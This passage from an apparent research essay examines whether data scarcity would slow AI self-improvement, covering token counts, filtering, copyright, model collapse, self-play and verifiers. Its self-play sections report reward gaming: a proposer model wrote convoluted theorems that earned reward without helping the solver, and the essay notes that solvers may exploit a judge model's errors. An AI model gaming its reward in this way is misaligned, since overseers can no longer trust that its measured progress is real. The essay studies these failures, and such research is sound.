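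Training sets of known size have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) lists about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.3, 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3 and up to 18 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, all released in 2024. At 2.4-fold growth a year, a set of 15 trillion would have reached about 86 trillion by 2026. DeepSeek-V4 used only 33 trillion, and two smaller developers reported far less, about 12 trillion in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and 12.5 trillion in *Motif 3* (2026). The leading American companies keep their figures secret and may be closer to the trend. But *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes an industry-wide pause in the growth of pretraining. Companies had run short of chips, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

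Token counts are also an imperfect measure of how much human writing a model was trained on. Motif's tokens are longer than most, so other developers' software would split its 12.5 trillion tokens of text into more than 15 trillion. Ordinary web text also makes up a shrinking share of training data. In the open collection behind *K2-Horizon* (2026), web pages and question-and-answer text make up 5.3 of about 21.6 terabytes. The rest is mostly worked mathematics, reasoning about code, and rewritten text.

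*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) presents the shortage as more immediate. It calculates that the next generation of models will need about ten times more data, and that the available text will cover only about 10% of that amount. This is right only if today's largest training runs already use all the available text. They probably don't, since DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion tokens are only about a third of the roughly 100 trillion distinct usable tokens that the web may hold, but the web estimate is uncertain enough to leave some doubt.

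These figures give a rough idea of how much of Bostrom's content overhang remains. At 100,000 words a book, a library of 20 million books contains about 2.5 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of what DeepSeek-V4 trained on. If a developer went from 33 trillion tokens to the full 300 trillion, the loss would fall by about 0.013, or less than 1%, according to the corrected formula. This is a very large extrapolation, because the formula comes from runs of at most 500 billion tokens, and some skills could improve much more than the average. Still, reading the rest of the web seems unlikely to start a sudden takeoff for a model that learns as present ones do.

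Progress would continue after the public text ran out. Epoch AI estimates that developers could keep training larger models on a fixed 300 trillion tokens, and that the gains would level off only after matching those from roughly a hundredfold increase in compute with unlimited data.

### Filtering

Raw web data contains menus, advertisements, spam and thousands of copies of the same article. After removing these, developers often use a small model to score the quality of the remaining text. A stricter filter gives better text but less of it.

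Strict filters can work well. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues describe, researchers got their best results after discarding half of an already cleaned web collection, which left about 10% of the original. Putting the discarded text back seemed no better than repeating the best 10%. Solar Open 2's developers used both a loose and a strict filter. They trained on 10 trillion tokens of broad text, then filtered the same collection again, much more strictly, and trained on another trillion tokens from what remained.

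A more capable AI system could presumably judge text better than today's filters do, but the benefit is limited by how much harmful text remains. Villalobos and colleagues cite one study in which better selection helped about as much as having 20% more data. They do not consider selection a promising way around a data shortage.

### How often a model can reread

Developers can stretch the supply of text further by training on it more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) found that up to about four passes over the same text were nearly as good as an equal amount of new text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) examined the limits of repetition in more detail. Its main experiment trained models with 23 million to 361 million weights for one to sixteen passes, and separate runs used models with up to 2 billion weights.

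The value of repeated text can be measured by comparing it with new text. If a model that reads one billion tokens four times performs as well as a model that reads three billion different tokens once, then the three billion tokens it reread helped as much as two billion new ones would have. Each repeated token is therefore worth, on average, two thirds of a new one.

On this measure, a second pass over the same text was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as new text, and further passes were worth less. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about four or five passes when the training run used up to 20 tokens per weight, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per weight. For a given ratio of tokens to weights, the number of weights made hardly any difference.

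However, the best number of passes through a fixed collection of text fell as models grew, from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion. For a collection of half a billion tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted curves predicted the lowest loss at 164 million weights and 5.3 passes. Using more compute for either a larger model or more passes made predictions on new text worse. Models also did worse when they were trained on one portion of the text several times in a row before moving to the next.

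Under ordinary training, a second pass over the same text is valuable, but a twentieth may make the model worse. This is a problem for an AI that tries to become superintelligent by training repeatedly on existing text. The evidence comes from models hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, and Chai and Xiong kept the training method the same. A more sample-efficient method, which learns more from the same data, could change how many passes are useful.

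### What the web leaves out

Even a very large collection can lack the material a particular skill requires. In an article on data bottlenecks, Forethought distinguishes between the quantity, quality and coverage of data. Increasing quantity adds more of what a collection already contains, such as extra encyclopedia articles. Improving quality provides better examples of the same skills, such as an expert's proof in place of a student's. Widening coverage adds knowledge and skills that were missing.

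Estimates of the text stock measure its quantity, and filtering improves its quality, but the text may still cover some kinds of work poorly. Forethought gives the example of a financial model in a spreadsheet. The web has many finished spreadsheets but few records of how an analyst built one, including the order of the steps, the checks and the choices. A system trained only on finished spreadsheets has to infer how they were built.

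Failed attempts are especially scarce in public data. A chemist may try thirty sets of conditions before a reaction works and then publish only the last. Readers of the paper don't learn which of the other twenty-nine look promising but waste a week. Such knowledge is a large part of research taste, the ability to guess which experiments are worth running. Forethought notes that there is plenty of public code but much less material that demonstrates good research taste.

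Some skills are never written down. willdepue calls undocumented processes and know-how in people's heads "the dark matter of the internet", and observes that AI systems tend to be weak where the web has little to offer. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* makes a similar point about records inside organisations. A medical system might need clinical, genetic and wearable-device data that hospitals, insurers and patients hold separately. OpenMined estimates that AI has used less than 0.01% of all data, but that total includes so much irrelevant material that the estimate is a poor guide to how much a model could improve.

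Public data covers software unusually well. Public archives of code often keep every change a programmer made, with the bug reports that prompted it and the tests it had to pass. The public web would be a good source of training data for AI research if that research were only programming. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes the researcher Tom Reed, who thinks it involves much more, including designing experiments, coordinating many projects and running enormous computing clusters. In his view, greater sample efficiency can't solve the problem because much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Forethought replies that companies automating their own research can see where the AI fails and design training tasks around those failures. Both could be right about different parts of the job, but the public web has little of the data that either describes.

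Forethought also identifies a gap in training data that would open during a takeoff. Today's models understand the transformer design largely because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. If an AI system invented a replacement, no such material would exist, and the next system might understand the new design less well than the old one. Developers could have AI write the missing material, but that would take time and compute.

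Forethought expects this to slow a takeoff without preventing it from accelerating. Suppose successive generations of AI would otherwise take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, each a quarter shorter than the last. If the missing literature makes every generation take 1.5 times as long, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so progress still speeds up. The argument depends on that multiplier staying the same. If each new design were further from anything people had written about, and the multiplier grew by a third every time, the generations would stop getting shorter. Forethought gives reasons to expect better learning methods to remove the handicap eventually, but nobody has measured how it would change.

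One of the best parts of the public record may also be getting worse. On Stack Overflow, programmers post code that doesn't work, describe what they have tried and get corrections from others, so the site preserves failures that don't appear in finished programs. Huxiu's *AI 正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* ("AI is eating up the internet, but we're running out of things to feed it", 2026) reports that monthly questions on the site fell from more than 200,000 to fewer than 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. People now ask AI systems many of those questions, and the companies that run the systems hold the conversations.

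New web pages are also less likely to be written by people. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release show signs of AI authorship. Such pages may be good, but they make crawling the web again a less reliable way for developers to gather new human experience.

### Blocking the crawlers

Estimates of the stock of public data assume that developers can keep collecting it. A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to stay away. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, examined these files and the terms of service for about 14,000 web domains, concentrating on the sources of C4, a widely used collection of web text from 2019. In about a year, sites had fully restricted some 5% of all the text in C4 and more than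 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the collection.

The difference between 5% and 28% suggests that the best sources are restricting access fastest. News organisations and large forums have lawyers and content to sell, unlike abandoned blogs. Blocking therefore reduces the quality and freshness of developers' data more than the number of lost tokens would indicate.

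A robots.txt file is a request that a crawler can ignore, but technical barriers have become stronger. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Even so, according to Huxiu, Cloudflare said in 2026 that AI traffic had overtaken human traffic. Much of that traffic is probably AI systems looking up pages for users rather than collecting them for training.

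Blocking crawlers also doesn't remove copies that already exist. Common Crawl has been archiving pages for well over a decade, and established developers have their own collections. When a site blocks crawlers today, most of its older pages have already been copied, so Bostrom's library remains largely available. Blocking mainly restricts the supply of new results and discussions.

### Copyright, settlements and licences

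In the United States, the main legal question is whether training on copyrighted work without permission counts as fair use. The first major rulings came in 2025 and reached different conclusions. In February, a federal judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used the publisher Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing search tool. Ross's product did not generate text, so it was unclear how far the decision applied to language models.

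Two decisions in June concerned language models directly. In a case authors brought against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use and that the company could also scan printed books it had bought. He did not extend this to the millions of pirated books it had downloaded and kept. In a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but on the narrower ground that the authors had not presented good evidence that Meta's models damaged the market for their books. He suggested that other authors with better evidence might win.

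Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated copies, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. A developer that had to pay that much for each of 20 million books would owe $60 billion, enough to make even the largest companies hesitate. But the settlement was about how Anthropic had obtained the books, and Alsup's ruling left open the much cheaper method of buying used copies and scanning them. At $5 a copy, a million books would cost $5 million before scanning.

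TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese report on AI companies buying up old books, describes single orders of 1,000 to a million copies and says that booksellers' sales rose fivefold within months. A million books hold only about 125 billion tokens, less than half a percent of DeepSeek-V4's training data, so the companies are presumably buying them for well-edited prose and subjects that the web covers badly.

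European courts have also disagreed. In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. The same month, the High Court in London largely rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, a maker of image generators, and held that a model is not an infringing copy if it does not store copies of pictures. Developers can respond to the Munich ruling by training their models to memorise less or by paying for the works. A higher court or legislature that required permission for all training would create a far greater obstacle, because nobody could negotiate separate permissions for billions of web pages.

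Licences let developers lawfully use some of the material that sites now block. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its discussions, and the *Wall Street Journal* valued a five-year agreement between OpenAI and the newspaper group News Corp at more than $250 million. Both sums are small next to AI companies' spending on compute, which Transformer puts in the tens of billions. willdepue estimates that developers already spend about $7 billion a year with outside data suppliers. Much of that pays experts to produce new material, which suggests that developers worry more about what existing text doesn't cover than about its price.

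Blocking and copyright have so far been an expense for leading developers, which hold old copies of much of the web and can afford to buy and scan books, license data and pay a settlement. A university laboratory or a new company can still train a respectable model on open collections such as those behind K2-Horizon, but it can't pay $60 million a year for one website, and a judgment the size of Anthropic's settlement would bankrupt it. willdepue expects leading models to grow less alike because each company is now buying data that the others do not have, whereas until recently they all learned from much the same internet.

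## Training data the system makes for itself

A developer that has already used most of the public text can have a model produce more training data. The model can write documents to train the next model, or it can attempt tasks and be trained on the attempts that pass a check. Checked attempts matter more to whether a system could keep improving beyond human level, because they can include solutions that nobody has written down, while documents written by a model mostly repeat what some model has already learned.

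### Rephrasing and distillation

The simplest way to make new text is to have a model rephrase existing text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes how a model rewrote web documents as English Wikipedia articles. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the originals. The researchers then trained a model with 300 million weights on a mixture of the two.

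Rewriting a document adds few facts and may lose some, but it puts the remaining facts in different words. A model that has read "insulin lowers blood sugar" only in that form may not use the fact when someone asks what happens after an insulin injection. It is more likely to learn the fact itself if it reads it in several wordings. Rephrasing therefore helps a model learn more from a document, but it can't supply the chemist's twenty-nine unpublished failures.

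Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, can pass on much more than wording. Transformer reports that large AI companies routinely use it to turn their biggest models into smaller, cheaper ones, and that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of distilling its models without permission. Distillation can help a developer that is behind catch up quickly. It helps the developer with the strongest model much less, because there is no stronger model to distill.

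### Model collapse

If each model learns only from text generated by the previous one, small errors can build up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, called this process model collapse. In its early stage, models lose the rare parts of the original data. Later, their output varies little and hardly resembles the original data.

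In the simplest case, a program draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, fits a new bell curve to them, draws 100 more from the new curve, and repeats. The usual fit measures the spread of the numbers around their own average, which always lies a little closer to them than the true average does. The fitted variance (the average squared distance from the middle) is therefore 1% too small on average. Each round starts from the previous round's curve and loses another 1% on average, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the original, or about 37%.

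Dividing the total squared distance by 99 instead of 100 corrects the 1% error, so the expected variance stays the same. Shumailov's team used this corrected fit and proved that the variance still shrinks to zero if the process runs long enough. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. In a few runs the curve becomes very wide, which keeps the average up, but in a typical run the variance falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds. With the uncorrected fit, it falls to about 13%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also found that biased estimates speed up collapse.

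The loss is much smaller with more data. With a million numbers in each round, the uncorrected fit loses only 0.01% of the expected variance over 100 rounds. But rare items can still be lost. If one document in a million describes a certain disease, a random sample of a million documents has a 37% chance of containing no description of it. A model trained only on such a sample would have no description of the disease to learn from.

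Shumailov and his colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million weights. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation of each passage, and trained the next model on the continuations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model trained on this generated text wrote about St Peter's Basilica "in Buenos Aires". Later models predicted real articles less well. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, performance fell only slightly.

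### Keeping the original text

In practice, developers usually keep their old data when they train a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing the old data with adding to it in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They trained small language models on 470 million tokens of children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and then trained the next model from scratch. Errors on unseen stories rose with each round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to everything they already had.

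The growing collection also gave the later models more text to train on, so the team checked whether size explained the difference. They trained models on equally large collections written entirely by the previous model. These models still got worse, though more slowly.

A simple mathematical model shows why keeping the original data helps. If each round replaces the data, it adds as much error as the first round did, so the total after 100 rounds is 100 times the first round's error. If each round instead adds new data to the old, the second round adds a quarter of the first round's error, the third adds a ninth, and so on, and the total never exceeds 1.65 times the first round's error. If the collection grows but contains only the latest model's output, the additions are a half, a third and so on, and the total rises slowly without limit.

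GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the children's stories used as the original data. The experiment therefore shows that a fixed starting collection can keep later models from drifting even if people didn't write it. But accumulation doesn't always work. In a test with pictures of faces, errors still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

Other researchers are more pessimistic, partly because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser's team considers collapse avoided if the error stays below a fixed limit. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites earlier work on accumulation showing that a model can meet that standard and still be worse than one trained only on the original data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that collapse can persist even when developers mix real and generated data, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*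 (2026) warns that even a small share of generated data can cause it.

These results mostly concern generated text that nobody has selected or improved, but developers can choose what to add. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested mixtures of ordinary web text with three kinds of model-written text. For high-quality rephrased text, a share of about 30% worked best at every scale tested. For text rewritten as questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% to 30% as models and datasets grew. Textbook-style writing helped mainly at larger scales. These percentages are rough because the detailed search tried 20% and 50% but nothing in between.

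If human text had to make up 70% of the training data, 100 trillion tokens of it would support a total of about 143 trillion. With datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, that would delay a shortage by about five months. Developers who had run out of human text might do better with a larger share of rephrased text than the experiment suggests, because they would otherwise have to repeat the same pages again. Still, rephrasing alone seems more likely to stretch the supply of data than to cause runaway improvement.

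### Learning from checked attempts

Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own successes, but it still needs problems to practise on. In self-play, the system supplies the problems too:

1. A proposer writes a task, such as a programming puzzle.
2. A solver makes several attempts at it.
3. A verifier marks each attempt right or wrong.
4. The training program adjusts the solver towards its correct attempts and the proposer towards tasks of a useful difficulty.

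The improved solver then gets new tasks. One network can act as both proposer and solver, but the verifier is usually a separate tool, such as a Python interpreter or Lean, which checks every step of a mathematical proof.

*CompassPlay* (2026) gives a common rule for scoring tasks. If the solver succeeds in a fraction s of its attempts, the proposer earns 1 − s, except that a task the solver always or never solves earns nothing. The proposer earns 0.625 for a task solved in three of eight attempts and 0.875 for a task solved in one of eight, so the rule favours tasks that the solver solves only rarely. As the solver improves, an old task earns less and the proposer has to find harder ones.

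### AlphaZero

The best precedent for this kind of learning is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the program started with the rules of each game but no human games to learn from.

AlphaZero's neural network estimates how good each move in a position is and who will win. A search program uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's initial estimate suggested. AlphaZero plays both sides this way until the rules decide the result. Training then adjusts the network to predict that result and to prefer the moves the search chose. The improved network makes the next search better, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

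Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against Stockfish. During training, it discovered on its own the 12 openings people play most often.

AlphaZero shows that a system can pass the best human performance very quickly without any human examples. The improvement was fast in calendar time partly because 5,000 specialised chips generated the games. A single chip would have needed more than two years to do what they did in four hours. The improvement was also continuous, since the researchers tracked AlphaZero's rating throughout training and anyone watching could have played against the intermediate versions.

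Chess suits self-play unusually well. Each game takes almost no computation and ends in a result, so the system can learn even from games played at random. Because it plays itself, its opponent is always exactly as strong as it is. Outside games, a system that is just starting to learn may fail every attempt at a hard problem, and then someone has to supply easier ones. The researchers also trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network couldn't play Go.

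### Absolute Zero

Language models can apply the same idea to a much wider range of tasks. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write short Python programs and set itself puzzles about them. For example, a program might sort a list of numbers and return the second-smallest, so that the list 5, 2, 9 gives 5. The model can practise predicting the output from the program and the input, finding an input that gives a certain output, or writing a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs.

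Python runs the programs to get the correct answers. It runs new programs twice to check that they work and give the same result both times. The researchers started the process with a single example, a program that returns its input.

The method raised the average score of a coding model with 7 billion weights on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. A version with 3 billion weights gained 5.7 points, and one with 14 billion gained 13.2. The two larger models started with almost the same score, so the largest benefited more from the same kind of training.

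"Zero data" describes only this last stage of training. Unlike AlphaZero, the model started with what it had learned from human text and code in pretraining. Most of its gain was in mathematics, where its average score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though the last stage trained it only on programs. That training may have improved its reasoning in general, or it may have helped it use mathematics it had already learned.

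### Questions from public documents

A Python interpreter can't check an answer about history or biology, so *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses public documents to check answers. One copy of a model reads a passage and writes a question whose answer is in it. Another copy has to answer without seeing the passage. The first copy gets the highest reward when the second answers correctly half the time.

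The questions become harder as training goes on. The model first generated a question about the Moon's diameter, using a passage about the solar system that states the figure directly. Later, it generated a question about the distance between a planet and its sun, given that the planet's moon exactly covers the sun during an eclipse. The answer was still in the passage, but the other copy had to work it out from the sizes of the two bodies.

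SPICE used only 20,000 documents, at most about 120 million tokens. It raised the average score of a model with 4 billion weights on a range of reasoning tests from 35.8 to 44.9. The Absolute Zero method raised the same model's score to 40.7. In a separate comparison, SPICE reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them, so about three fifths of the improvement came from self-play that needed no documents.

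Using only mathematical documents gave the best mathematics scores, but the model did worse on general reasoning than when the documents covered a wider range of subjects. Self-play therefore still depends on which subjects the documents cover.

Among these experiments, SPICE is the closest to the public-data route. It shows that a model can learn from text by making problems out of it, as well as by predicting the next word, and that a small collection of documents is enough for a sizeable gain. However, the documents serve as the answer key, so if a document is wrong, training rewards the wrong answer. A document also cannot confirm an answer that goes beyond what its writer knew.

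### New ability or hidden ability?

Higher test scores don't show whether self-play and other reinforcement learning give a model new abilities or only make it use its existing ones more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), who include several of the people behind Absolute Zero, tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem.

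A test with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves one problem in 10% of its attempts and the other in 2%. Afterwards, it solves the first in 60% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 6% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would solve only the first.

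Yue's team found this pattern in mathematics, coding and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models did better with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers read the original model's reasoning on 25 hard school problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them, so lucky guesses didn't explain the result. Distillation, by contrast, taught models solutions that were new to them.

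Some of the loss may come from how developers train models. If the original model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, a batch of eight attempts has only a 4% chance of containing a success. The batch usually contains only failures, and learning from other problems may make the rare solution rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the problems models lost the ability to solve were mostly of this kind. In a test with 3,000 problems, the researchers preserved the rare solutions by keeping the model close to its original behaviour on the problems at risk.

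A model also learns nothing from a problem if it fails every attempt, so reinforcement learning on a fixed set of very hard problems may never get started. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, can teach a model to do things it originally couldn't. This is the main reason to have a proposer write easier versions of hard problems.

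The distinction between new and existing abilities is less clear for long tasks. A model that gets each step of a 30-step proof right half the time would need about a billion attempts to complete it once. If training raises its success at each step to 95%, it completes the proof in about one attempt in five. In practice, the model can now prove something it couldn't prove before, though one could also say it has only become more reliable at things it could already do.

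AlphaZero's network began with random weights, so its success shows that learning from checked attempts can create ability, contrary to the strongest sceptical claim. Yue's results are better evidence about how long the gains from ordinary reinforcement learning would last. If training only makes a model's rare successes common, improvement has to end once they are. A long takeoff would require the method to keep making the model able to solve new problems.

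### Where self-play levels off

Experiments with longer runs suggest this is difficult. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 3,323 theorems for about 200 rounds. For each theorem the solver had not proved, a proposer wrote a simpler, related one. The team found several ways such a loop can stall.

One problem was that the proposer could earn its reward without helping the solver. It learned to write long, convoluted theorems that joined many alternative conclusions with "or". These were hard enough to score well, and the solver could prove some of them, but it learned little about the original theorems from practising on them. More than 80% of the proposer's theorems eventually had this form, compared with under 10% of the originals.

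The proposer could also stop producing useful theorems. When the researchers stopped training it, the solver soon mastered everything the proposer produced. In another test, the solver became so predictable that it either always or never proved a given theorem, so the proposer earned no reward and learned nothing.

Bailey's team added a guide, another copy of the model that scored each new theorem for relevance and simplicity. With the guide, their fitted curve levelled off at 67.1% of the theorems, compared with 65.5% without it. The guide only delayed the plateau, and it depended on human judgement, because the researchers had read many generated theorems and adjusted its instructions to penalise the faults they saw.

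The model had 7 billion weights and eventually proved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion. The comparison favored the smaller model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem during training, while the larger one made four.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that selecting the tasks matters more than designing the reward. Self-play stayed stable under every reward they tried when a strict filter controlled which tasks entered training, even when the reward only favoured answers on which the solver agreed with itself. None of the rewards kept it stable without the filter. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review, overstates this result when it reports that collapse is the default if either the filter or the reward fails, because a strict filter was enough even with a poor reward.

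Both kinds of self-made data therefore depend heavily on selection. Without it, training on generated text leads to model collapse, and generated tasks can ruin self-play. A more capable system might select better, which would make later rounds more productive, but we can't assume this from progress in early rounds. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can become better at its tasks without becoming better at improving itself.

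### How checking takes a model beyond human texts

A model can go beyond its training text because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. A model that solves a difficult problem once in 1,000 attempts will produce about ten correct solutions in 10,000. A perfect verifier finds all ten and discards the rest, and nobody needs to know the answer in advance. If training on those ten raises the success rate to one in 100, the next 10,000 attempts will produce about 100 correct solutions.

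In mathematics, Lean can act as the verifier, accepting a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, whoever or whatever wrote it. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning alone failed to prove 1,346 of the theorems in 4 million attempts. With self-play, the model found proofs that Lean accepted for almost 10% of these after 8 million attempts. The theorems came from school and undergraduate mathematics, but Lean would check a proof of an open problem the same way.

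Lean does not check whether a formal statement means what its writer intended. A translation error can make an ordinary exercise trivial or impossible, and Bailey's team had to use another model to remove the impossible ones. A system that writes its own theorems also needs a way other than Lean to decide which are worth proving.

### Slow, noisy and disputed feedback

The method works less well when checking takes a long time. If every round of self-play had to wait a month for a laboratory result, 200 rounds would take almost 17 years. A system could run many experiments at once and learn more from each, but it would still have to wait for each round's results before using them to plan the next.

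Mistakes by the verifier do the most damage on the hardest problems. The model described earlier produces ten correct solutions in 10,000 attempts. If its verifier accepts 1% of the incorrect ones, about 100 wrong solutions will join the ten right ones, and more than nine tenths of the new training data will be wrong. On a problem that the model solves half the time, the same verifier would accept about 50 wrong solutions and 5,000 right ones. A verifier that seems reliable today could therefore become useless as a system moves to harder problems.

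An earlier system, R-Zero, shows this kind of decline. It generated its own questions and, with no outside source of correct answers, labeled them with its own answers. Its scores rose at first but fell after three or four rounds. According to Liu and colleagues, the share of correct labels had dropped from 79% to 63%.

For some tasks, people do not agree on what a correct answer is. Good editors may disagree about an essay, and experienced researchers about which experiment to run next. *SARL* (2026) describes the need for objective answers and automatic checks as a bottleneck, and proposes rewarding the structure of a model's reasoning instead. Developers can also train a model to act as a judge. But a judge can make systematic errors, and a solver rewarded according to its judgments may learn to exploit them, much as Bailey's proposer learned to write convoluted theorems.

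Bailey and colleagues suggest that a perfect verifier may not be necessary, because people often learn from problems they set themselves even though they check their own answers imperfectly. It is still unclear how imperfect a verifier can be, and for how many rounds.

Building good tasks and checks also takes skilled people. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for several leading AI developers, told Transformer that a shortage of experts severely limits the work. To train models against certain attacks, for example, his company needs people who are very good at carrying them out, and there are few of them. AI systems may take over more of this work, but until they do, the supply of experts limits how quickly self-play can spread to new subjects.

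### The human-quality ceiling

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the highest quality of training data that developers can easily get from human experts or human work. Developers can reach that ceiling by extracting good data that already exist in some form. OpenAI, for instance, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training. AI systems have to construct any better data themselves, because there is none left to extract.

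A model might make better training data for itself by thinking for a long time. It could spend a day on a problem that it would normally answer in a minute, and developers could then train it to reach the better answer quickly. AlphaZero's search similarly found better moves for its network to learn from. People can also help train models beyond human ability by setting problems whose solutions they can check but not find.

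Davidson expects construction to be harder than extraction, which would slow progress. But he thinks progress could still accelerate, because the added difficulty applies equally to every step. Forethought gives the same reason when discussing the missing literature on new AI designs.

Here too, the conclusion fails if the handicap grows fast enough from step to step to cancel the underlying acceleration. In Davidson's example, without the handicap, an AI system would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. The handicap would have to quadruple between those two steps to cancel the acceleration, which seems a lot. If each step were only 10% shorter than the last without the handicap, an increase of about 11% in the handicap would be enough. His conclusion is therefore much safer if the underlying acceleration is strong.

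Whether the handicap grows probably depends on the verifier. In chess it need not grow, because the rules determine the winner as easily in a game between champions as in one between beginners. The same is largely true of formal proofs, although longer ones take more computation to check. In subjects where testing better ideas requires longer experiments or more careful judgement, each step could be harder to check than the last. The plateaus in self-play are some evidence that good data become harder to construct. But those experiments kept the model's size and training method fixed, while a system doing AI research would try to improve both.

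Davidson also considers that data may gradually become harder to improve as they approach the ceiling. In that case, past progress already reflects some of the slowdown, and progress after the ceiling could accelerate more than the past trend suggests. He thinks a distinct change at the ceiling is more likely, though he notes that data in many areas are already close to it. If AI progress in those areas has not slowed, the effect may be small.

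Even a constant handicap could mislead people watching for acceleration. Without the handicap, four successive generations of AI might take 12, 9, 6.75 and about 5 months. If the ceiling comes after the first and each later generation takes 50% longer, they would take 12, 13.5, about 10 and 7.6 months. Progress would appear to slow for one generation before speeding up again.

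## Learning more from the same data

A better learning algorithm could let models learn far more from the text developers already have, without new documents or self-generated problems. For systems built like today's, this potential gain is most of what remains of Bostrom's content overhang. The main reason to think such an algorithm is possible is that people learn to read, reason and do research from far less text than a language model needs.

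### How much text a person needs

*The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. DeepSeek-V4 trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 165,000 times as many. Forethought estimates that the general gap between AI models and people is a factor of 100,000 to a million.

These figures count only words, and only from birth, so they leave out the hundreds of millions of years in which evolution shaped the brain. Some people compare that process to pretraining, though the genome's size weakens the comparison. Its 3 billion base pairs can store less than a gigabyte, too little to hold a trained network, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. *The data black hole* suggests that evolution found good settings for learning and good goals to learn towards, and that each brain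 still has to do the learning itself.

Children also see and touch the things people talk about. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that a child's eyes send the brain about 300 terabytes by the age of 12. That is roughly 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text, so by this measure the child has received more data than the model. But Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that people born blind are about as intelligent as everyone else, so the volume of visual data can't explain much.

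The brain is also larger than current models, with 100 to 150 trillion synapses, and larger models need less text to reach the same loss. *The data black hole* uses Hoffmann's formula to show that size alone doesn't close the gap. Even an infinitely large model would cut the text needed by a factor of only about 8.5, or 7 with the corrected constants, compared with a model that splits its compute optimally between size and text.

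People also choose what to observe. A child who wonders what a magnet does can try it on a key, a coin and the fridge, whereas pretraining gives a model whatever text comes next. *You can't skip exploration* notes that "sample efficiency" can mean drawing more general lessons from the same observations or choosing observations that teach more. *Reinforcement learning, agency and taste* gives control over exploration as a reason people need less data than pretraining does. If that control explains much of the human advantage, a better algorithm would gain less from a fixed dataset than the gap in data use suggests.

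Comparisons of single skills can be even less fair. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after 16 years of watching things move. *Dissolving* describes an experiment in which people finished a simple video game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the objects so that players couldn't recognise them, they took more than 20 minutes.

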